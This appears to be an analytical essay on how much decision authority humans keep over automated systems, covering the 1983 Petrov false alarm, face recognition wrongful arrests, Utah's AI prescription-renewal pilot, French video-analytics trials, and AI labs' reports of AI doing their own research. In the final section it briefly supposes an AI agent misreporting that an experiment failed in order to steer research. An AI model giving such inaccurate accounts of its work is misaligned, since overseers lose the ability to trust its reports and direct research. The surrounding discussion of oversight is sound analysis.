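On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and had not fully trusted the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile engines.

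Petrov's reasoning resembles the calculation above, because he weighed the machine's rating against what he knew about how a war would probably start. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, since the missiles would not yet have risen above their horizon. It became strong evidence several minutes later, when missiles should have appeared and did not. Until these independent sensors could settle the question, Petrov had to rely on his own doubts about the alarm.

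The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is too strong. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the alarm as genuine. He later admitted that he had been far from certain it was false. Still, another officer, following the rating on the screen, might have reported an attack to leaders who already feared one. The case is good evidence that a human can supply context a machine lacks, but it would be unwise to build a warning system that needs someone like Petrov on every shift.

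### Whether better automation would make launch safer

Advocates of automation can draw the opposite lesson from the same two events. A program that compared each flash with the angle of the sun might have rejected the 1983 signals before Petrov saw an alarm, and a check that data came from live sensors might have kept the 1979 scenario off the screens. They can argue that the Soviet system failed partly because it was crude, and that with a better one Petrov would not have had to guess.

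Better software could also give a president more time. If she has ten minutes and her staff spend four of them comparing signals and preparing a briefing, she has six left. If software cuts the staff's work to one minute, she has nine. The extra three minutes could allow a radar to confirm or contradict the satellite warning before she decides.

Fewer false alarms would make each alarm more informative. In the quiet-day example, cutting false alarms to a tenth raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%. Cutting them to a hundredth raises it to only 50%.

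The weak point in this case is how people would respond to a system that was hardly ever wrong. Suppose leaders would launch by mistake on one false alarm in a thousand. If a false alarm occurs on one day in ten thousand, the daily risk of a mistaken launch is one in ten million. Now suppose false alarms become ten times rarer, but leaders trust the system more and would launch on one false alarm in fifty. The daily risk doubles to one in five million. Better warning reduces the danger only if people's readiness to act on a false alarm grows by a smaller factor than false alarms decline. These numbers are invented, and there are no real ones. Experiments have shown people following wrong advice about job applicants and defendants, but none has put anyone in a president's position.

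Limiting what the software may do with an alarm can partly separate the two effects. It could be allowed to cast doubt on an alarm, for example by flagging a misleading sun angle or conflicting radar data, while only people who had seen both sensors separately could confirm an attack. Gillibrand's bill contains part of this idea. For the high-consequence uses of AI it covers, the accountable human must have the information needed to understand the basis for significant outputs, as far as is technically feasible. The risk is that doubts raised by software might lead staff to dismiss a real attack. That would do less harm to a country whose forces could survive a first strike, as the Pentagon says American forces can, than to one that expected to lose its weapons on the ground.

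## Face recognition matches that may not justify an arrest alone

In missile warning, a second sensor is valuable because it makes different mistakes from the first, and American police departments that use face recognition commonly have a rule based on the same idea. A match between a suspect's image and a photo on file is only a lead, and officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. An arrest requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the individual committed the crime. The rule leaves that judgment to the detective and to any judge who signs a warrant. Under the St. Louis policy, quoted in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Even weak additional evidence can satisfy this wording, which is also the difficulty with "solely" in Article 22.

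### From a probe image to an arrest

A search begins with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a numerical description called a template and compares it with templates of the photos on file. It returns a list of the people who look most similar, and an examiner or detective picks one. The detective may then compare the two faces or show a witness a photo lineup, which mixes the candidate's picture with pictures of other people, called fillers. A detective who thinks the evidence is sufficient describes it to a judge, who can issue a warrant. These searches normally happen after the crime, unlike the live scanning that European police may sometimes start before a court approves it, so there is usually time to check the result.

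A larger database can produce more misleading lookalikes. Suppose that software confuses one stranger in 100,000 with the person in the image. A search of 250,000 people, about the number of mug shots in the St. Louis system, would turn up two or three innocent lookalikes, and a search of 10 million would turn up about 100. The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong, a point made in a lawsuit described in WUWF's *An AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

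A match score is easy to misread. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office explains that its score rates how similar the patterns in two photos are. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean an 85% chance that the photos show the same person.

### Why a witness may not confirm a match

A person who checks a match by comparing the faces is looking for the same resemblance the software searched for. In a case of stolen watches, Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photos the software had returned. She later testified that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. Williams was innocent. The similarities she noticed may have been real, but they were probably also why the software had returned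 his photo.

A witness's identification is weaker evidence of guilt if software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. Suppose that before a lineup there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. In 200 such lineups, witnesses would pick 80 guilty suspects and 10 innocent ones, so a pick would raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 89%. But if software had chosen the innocent suspects because they resembled the culprit, witnesses might pick them 60% of the time. Witnesses would then pick 60 innocent suspects along with the 80 guilty ones, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt only to 57%.

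The table extends this example to a second witness and a weaker starting case. All its figures are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the two witnesses make mistakes independently.

| Chance of guilt before the lineup | Witnesses who pick the suspect | If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time | If they pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One | 89% | 57% |
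| 50% | Two | 98% | 64% |
| 10% | One | 47% | 13% |
| 10% | Two | 88% | 16% |

American courts have not tied probable cause to a percentage, and a 57% chance of guilt might well satisfy it. The last two rows are more troubling. When little besides the match points to a suspect, the chance of guilt can be 16% even with two confident witnesses, although the file would appear to contain three pieces of evidence.

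The choice of fillers can make a wrong identification more likely. Officers select fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complaint quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The candidate is therefore likely to be the person in the lineup who looks most like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect trick a witness this way. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

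In Jalil Richardson's case, one face recognition match led to further evidence that seemed to confirm it. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. Software matched footage of the seller, with a score of 85%, to Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina. The buyer and his brother, who had both spent about 30 minutes with the seller, separately picked Richardson from a photo lineup. Action News Jax's *JSO* reports that a judge signed the warrant, and that a second judge found probable cause after a hearing at which the buyer identified Richardson again. Richardson spent 86 days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2026, after timesheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina.

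The sheriff's office maintains that face recognition was only one of its tools, and it did have two eyewitnesses. It had followed the lead-only rule as most people would read it. But the software had chosen the face that both witnesses were shown, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than if police had found Richardson another way. Checking his whereabouts would have been more useful, because someone who looks like the thief is no more likely than anyone else to have been in Jacksonville that day.

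### What police records show

The Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had corroborated the matches. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

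The findings show that officers often did not follow the written rule. These 23 departments are not a random sample, though, so the two-thirds share can't be generalized to all American departments. An arrest without other evidence can also catch the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, where the Post found four such arrests, one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft.

Christopher Gatlin's arrest shows how the final checks can fail. In 2021 St. Louis detectives ran a face recognition search on a blurry image of a partly covered face to find a man who had beaten a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first leaned towards another man in a lineup, but a detective prompted him until he chose Gatlin. His initial leaning should have counted in Gatlin's favour. On the figures used above, a witness's failure to pick the suspect lowers the chance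 of guilt from 50% to 33%, even if the suspect closely resembles the culprit. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

A judge who reviews a warrant application can usually weigh only what the police include in it. The complaint against Gatlin said that he "has been identified", without explaining how. Police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's 300 miles from his home. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial, and a search of licence plate records that found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area. If these allegations are true, the judge's review provided little protection, because the officer had withheld the reasons to refuse the warrant.

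In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky made the limit more than a matter of department policy, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed against a Florence detective who had matched a bank's security footage to Osorio's mug shot. Osorio was at work in Nebraska when the suspect presented a fraudulent cheque in Kentucky. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial, reports that the detective's sworn statement attributed the match to investigative tools and did not mention AI.

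The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. A lineup built around the match might count, as it apparently did for the two judges in Richardson's case.

### Recent wrongful arrests and the case for the tool

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests linked to face recognition since 2019. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, for an offence committed by a man who was 5 feet 6 inches tall, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent about six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota. Her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit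 from Tennessee woman*, alleges that she had never been to North Dakota.

More accurate software would prevent some of these arrests but not all, because a correct match shows only who is in a picture, and detectives still have to establish what that person did. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that officers arrested a man named Nick because someone had sent his photos to an undercover officer posing as a child. The software had identified him correctly, but the sender was someone else who had copied the photos from the internet. In Miami, police arrested Jason Vernau after correctly matching him to bank footage, but the bank had sent them a clip of the wrong customer.

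Police want face recognition because they often have an image of a suspect but no name. Milwaukee's police department stopped using it in February 2026 after public opposition, but still called it useful for finding violent criminals. In FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*, the city's police union argues that it can help solve more cases without replacing ordinary police work. The union has a point, because a detective who would otherwise have no suspect can use a match to decide whose phone records or fingerprints to check, and those can clear an innocent person as well as incriminate a guilty one. Identifying suspects without the software also leads to mistakes. More than a quarter of American exonerations since 1989 involved a mistaken witness, in many cases long before police had face recognition.

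The investigation of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol is face recognition's best-known success. It led to more than 1,200 convictions, but investigators also used phone location data and social media posts, so the total doesn't show how many of those people they would have missed without face recognition. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told Milwaukee officials that the technology's benefits were unproven (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). She told the Post that nobody had independently tested its accuracy as police typically use it. A fair test would compare similar cases with and without a face recognition search, and count the innocent people police pursued as well as the crimes they solved.

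Defenders can also point out that 15 known wrongful arrests is a small number compared with the number of searches. One New York police unit ran 26,000 in 2025 alone, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. But the known cases are a minimum. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reported that police in 15 states used face recognition in more than 1,000 investigations over four years and seldom disclosed it. People who don't know that software led police to them have little chance of challenging the match.

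### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition search and held him for 30 hours. The city had no policy on face recognition when officers ran the search, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. It had a policy by February 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. That August the police chief announced stricter rules. In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000, without admitting liability, and agreed to rules that a court can enforce for four years.

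The settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) goes further than the usual rule that a match is only a lead. Officers may not seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification. They need additional independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data. They also need independent evidence before they may hold a lineup. This moves a case from the table's lower rows towards the upper ones before a witness sees anyone's photo. The witness still isn't independent of the software, but the case depends much less on the witness.

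Other rules deal with the lineup and the judge:

- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect presents the photos one at a time and must not mention face recognition.
- The suspect's photo may not come from the face recognition search, and fillers must not be near-doubles of the suspect.
- Any warrant request must include a report on the search, with the original image and anything that made it less reliable. The report warns that every result is false if the culprit has no photo in the database.
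- The report must also list how many other photos of the candidate the database holds and when police took them. If the software passed over several recent photos of the same man, a judge has a reason to doubt the match.

A second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off on each lead, and two commanders must approve any resulting arrest. These approvals are probably the weakest part of the settlement because everyone who signs might be looking at the same two faces. The commanders can provide a better check by examining the other evidence, which officers are asked to record on the form.

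Detroit's police now use face recognition much less often. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One of the nine produced a lead. The settlement probably contributed to the decline, but the chief's earlier rules and the embarrassment of three lawsuits may have too. The count would leave out any search that another force ran informally for a Detroit officer. There is no sign that this happened in Detroit, but Milwaukee's police had been relying on other agencies for searches without a written procedure.

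These figures are almost no help in judging whether Detroit's arrests now rest on better evidence. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests, which includes none by Detroit police after Woodruff's. But the 236 searches in 2021 and 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest, and at that rate there would be about an 85% chance that the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 led to none, even if officers had changed nothing else.

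The settlement ordered an audit of arrests from 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead. Auditors must record what independent evidence supported each arrest. An outsider could compare their findings with the forms that officers have filled in since, though there is very little to compare in a year with one lead. The court's power to enforce the agreement ends in June 2028, after which the police can ask the city's Board of Police Commissioners for looser rules.

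## Pilot programmes in prescribing and public surveillance

Detroit's stricter rules on face recognition expire in 2028 unless someone renews them. In a pilot programme, the exemption from a rule expires instead. A government suspends the rule for one project and a fixed time, usually to find out whether the rule is still necessary. A standing scheme for such exemptions is called a regulatory sandbox.

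While the exemption lasts, the project hires staff, signs contracts and gains users. By the end date, everyone involved has something to lose, and someone has to tell them to go back to the old way. The people the rule protected may not know that anything has changed. The burden of proof also tends to shift from the trial's backers, who had to argue that it was safe enough to begin, to its opponents, who have to show that it went badly enough to stop. Medicare's WISeR pilot will have run for six years by its planned end in 2031.

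Some trials end on schedule. Governments extend others because the results were good or because a particular question needs more time. A government can also extend a trial whose results were poor or missing, and if it does so repeatedly, the trial's exemption has replaced the rule without anyone repealing it. Officials must now decide whether to end or extend Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions and France's trial of software that watches crowds.

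### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to renew a prescription that has run out of refills. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it relax state rules for one company at a time. The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions and can connect people with a doctor by video. Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the state announced the service on 6 January 2026.

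All three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It allows Doctronic's software to authorise prescription renewals for 12 months, and the state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. The licensing law has not changed and still binds every other company. Neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own rules, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

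A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

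The agreement reduces doctors' oversight in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to review every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors would check a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

A sample of 250 is small for finding rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, there is about a 78% chance that 250 renewals include none. The office later tightened this condition and now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can leave the first phase. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of about 250. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

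### Patients who run out of medicine

One argument for the pilot is that it could help people who miss doses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending a year. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone whose blood pressure pills run out during that wait may stop taking them.

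Faster renewals would prevent only some of these deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. That share includes people who cannot afford the medicine, and a $4 software renewal doesn't lower the drug's price.

The office also argues that the decision Utah reserves for clinicians is often a formality already. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests and looks only briefly at each patient's recent results. Utah's pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. Software that asks every patient the same safety questions might do better than a tired doctor.

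In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each prescription renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this review patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and asked the state to suspend it at once.

The office concedes that emergency doctors and pharmacists, who also work with incomplete records, can at least see or speak to the patient, and that test results and past notes, which Surescripts does not contain, matter most in long-term illness. It still decided against requiring access to a patient's full record. Doctronic would instead have to recommend such access or offer a free video visit, and record the reason if a patient declined. For apixaban, a blood thinner, the office proposed screening questions before each refill and a doctor's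 visit at about day 90.

Utah refused to suspend the pilot. The state Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it will stop being true for each group of drugs that moves to the second phase, when the board's objection matters most.

### What five months of results measured

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software passed the other 28% to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Overall, the doctor's judgement matched the software's in about 85% of requests.

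The state also reported that the first or a second doctor had approved 97% of the recommended renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the software's recommendations.

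All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on what its software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor would not see that anything was missing. Pavelle said that doctors were still in the loop but that "the AI is still doing all the work". The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which could check for such gaps by having outside doctors interview some of the same patients.

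The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, which makes some sense because a doctor's check adds time and would hide any gain in speed. But it means the state will have to take doctors out of most decisions before it can learn whether doing so was worthwhile.

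The company also plans to change the system the doctors have been checking. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every request that doctors thought it had been too cautious about, its renewal rate would rise from 72% to about 81%, and the first-phase results would apply to an earlier version. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford University, warns that once people have accepted a tool, vendors can make significant changes to it with less scrutiny than at the start.

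### A doctor's name on the prescription

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but from the second phase that doctor does not have to see the request before the patient gets the medicine. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors approve renewals "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but the regulator has given up its usual way of checking whether the named prescriber exercised any judgment.

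Doctronic's terms of service had said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice disclaimer and exempt renewals from the limit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, lists clearer terms on liability among the changes made. Companies in the programme must also insure against AI errors. The office removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine. These corrections are evidence that supervision of the pilot has had some effect, and several followed public criticism.

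### Extending and copying the pilot

Utah changed the time limit for such pilots while this one was running. The earlier law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-305. Program extension*, allowed 12 months and one 12-month extension. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised that section from 6 May, and the office now says it may grant two extensions. Doctronic's agreement still provides for one, which would take the pilot to October 2027. If the parties amended it to allow a second, the pilot could run until October 2028.

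In late November 2026, the office's FAQ still gave the pilot's dates as October 2025 to October 2026, but discussed the pilot in the present tense. According to the FAQ, the office had to decide on any continuation, but no decision was reported there, so patients could not tell from it whether the exemption remained in force.

Utah had meanwhile allowed a second company, Legion Health, to use AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that are not controlled substances. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems.

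The third company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewing treatments that a clinician has already chosen. Its software examines a scan of the patient's face, grades the acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will check prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. They will review those for the next 400 weekly, after the software has sent them, and then at least 10% each month. Acne creams carry much less risk than blood thinners, so a shorter period of advance checks is fair. But the published Doctronic results come from a phase in which doctors approved everything, so they are little help in judging what happens when doctors stop doing so.

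The newer pilots have better safeguards in some respects. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Pilots that diagnose and treat must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors before they can leave the first stage. Doctronic's agreement named matching doctors' verdicts as a benchmark but set no pass mark. Its software would fail a 95% test based on the first doctor's verdicts but pass if the second doctor's were included, so the state needs to specify how it measures agreement as well as the pass mark.

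In January, Doctronic's founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and in the summer Pavelle still mentioned talks with Arizona. Neither report of these talks describes an approval outside Utah.

### France's cameras after the Olympics

France passed a law in May 2023 to prepare for the Paris Olympics. Article 10 allowed the police and transport operators to test software that analyses video from surveillance cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including an abandoned object, a person on the ground and a dangerously dense crowd. The law banned face recognition and set an end date of 31 March 2025 for the tests.

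The law reserved decisions for humans. The software could only draw an operator's attention to an event, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Like the rule that a face recognition match is only a lead, this does not limit the software's role in the steps before a decision. Suppose an operator is responsible for 300 cameras and can watch ten at a time. If she turns to whichever cameras raise an alert, the software largely determines what she sees, although she decides how to respond.

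How much authority the alerts carry depends on how good they are. An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, reported in January 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas or vehicles going the wrong way, less reliable at judging crowds, and poor at recognising abandoned objects and falls. Operators who receive many false alerts have to keep looking for themselves, so weak software probably left them with most of the real authority. Better software would strengthen the case for extending the trial but, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, give operators less reason to check.

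Michel Barnier's government had said in October 2024 that it favoured wider use, three months before the committee reported. Parliament then added an extension to a bill on security in public transport. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck it out on 24 April 2025, after the trial had lapsed on 31 March. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, explains in a legal brief that the Council found no link, even an indirect one, between the extension and the original bill. The Council therefore ruled on how Parliament had passed the extension and did not decide whether the software worked or threatened privacy.

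Parliament revived the software trial through the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which moved the end date to 31 December 2027. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), from Socialist deputies, would have deleted the article, but the lower house's law committee rejected the amendment. According to a record from the Assemblée nationale, a deputy who supported the extension told the committee that the first trial had been too short, especially for the algorithms. The deputy also said that an experiment is not meant to go on for ever, and acknowledged that the new dates would not cover the 2030 Games, which start about two years after the trial's new end date.

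A third proposal soon followed, to extend the trial and widen its scope as part of a bill on public order. The Sénat's *Prolongation et élargissement du champ de l'expérimentation de la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) covers the debate on 20 May. The article on the trial was later dropped in the lower house, and the government proposed restoring it with an end date of 31 December 2030, according to the Assemblée nationale's text. A right-wing group called the software operationally useful. Green deputies, who wanted to keep the 2027 end date, replied in an amendment at the Assemblée nationale that no evaluation had convincingly shown it to be effective.

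The Senate now lists the bill under the number 2026-798, which looks like the number of an enacted law, but it is unclear from this whether the final text kept the extension. If it did, a trial planned to last less than two years will have run, with a gap, for more than seven and a half. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale have also used the trial as a model for an amendment that would apply similar conditions to shopkeepers who use software to analyse footage from their own cameras.

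### Who has to act for a trial to continue

| | Utah and Doctronic | French video surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| What the trial changes | Software may make the reserved decision | Software alerts a human, who decides |
| First end date | October 2026 | 31 March 2025 |
| Later end date | October 2027, or 2028 under the new limit, if extended | 31 December 2027, with 2030 proposed |
| Published measures | Agreement between software and doctors | Performance for each type of event |
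| Who evaluated | The company's doctors, with an outside review begun | An independent committee |
| Who must act to continue | The state AI office | Parliament |

Both trials stop unless someone acts, which is the safer default. In France, extending the trial requires legislators to propose a text, defend it and vote on it. The government needed several bills, opponents could see each one, and a court blocked the first, but the government could try again with the next suitable bill. The evaluation also provided only weak support for the extensions. The argument that the first trial was too short could justify more time if Parliament named the missing evidence and how the operators would collect it, but the same argument can be made whenever results disappoint.

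In Utah, the office that negotiated the agreement also supervises the pilot and decides whether to extend it. The office can act quickly if patients are at risk, since it may cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason. It can also extend the pilot without a vote, and because it exists partly to encourage innovation, it has some interest in the success of its first clinical trial. Patients who come to depend on the service will add to the pressure to extend it. Pavelle said that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

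Neither France nor Utah specified in advance which results would end its trial. France ordered an evaluation without attaching any consequence to its findings. Utah's 95% threshold for newer pilots comes closer, but it determines when doctors may check less. A company that misses it stays under full review and does not have to stop.

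## Decisions AI companies say their staff still make

The trials in Utah and France end unless a public body extends them. AI companies are also handing more of their own work to AI, but they need nobody's permission to hand over more. Two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published accounts of which decisions their staff still make and how much of the surrounding work their models now do. These accounts matter because both companies think AI may eventually design its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement.

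### What the companies say people decide

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's staff still decide what to research and which findings are worth following up, and make the final decision on expanding, halting or releasing a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, is more tentative, describing humans as better "for now" at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

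Both statements describe current practice, and neither is a commitment to continue it. If either company let a model choose the company's next research project, it could say that circumstances had changed, and nobody could accuse it of breaking a rule.

The work around these decisions has changed quickly. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review its work. In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out a task over many steps, did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a human worked. A researcher who spent half her day checking her share of that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

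OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. This supports the claim that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A one-page plan may commit a team to a month of work that takes hundreds of pages of code. An agent could also end a line of research without writing any plan, by wrongly reporting that an experiment failed.

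*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to research. It argues that human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the objections as well as the evidence, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

### What "leads" means

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the agents. The figure that attracted the most attention was that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

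The word "leads" comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work it measured.

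"Led" therefore describes how much of a task Claude completes after someone has assigned it. An engineer who asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing has set the priority herself, even if Claude does nearly everything. In principle, all of Anthropic's research could reach AL4 while its staff chose every project.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% figure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did these tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels of AI involvement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work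 is risky and that there is no standard method.

It is hard to say which way the ratings might err. A model might rate work like its own too highly. Written records could also exaggerate AI's share, since an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher's thinking on the way home goes unrecorded. The result may also depend on wording. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so well over half of the total was one level below "leads", and a slightly looser reading of "most of a task" could move a lot of it up.

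Human raters could test this with a small sample. If they rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and put 26% of them at AL4, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm a rise from 1% to 26%, but not to track small monthly changes.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper published by the research centre GovAI, proposes further measures, including how researchers divide their time. Such records would be better evidence of who holds authority than an automation level is. If a manager approved twice as many research plans as a year earlier in the same number of hours, she would probably be relying more on the people or AI systems that had drafted them.

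### Choosing what to research

Anthropic has tested whether Claude could make some of the choices that researchers now make. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human's or the AI's next step was better. The step from the best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51% of these comparisons, and the step from the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

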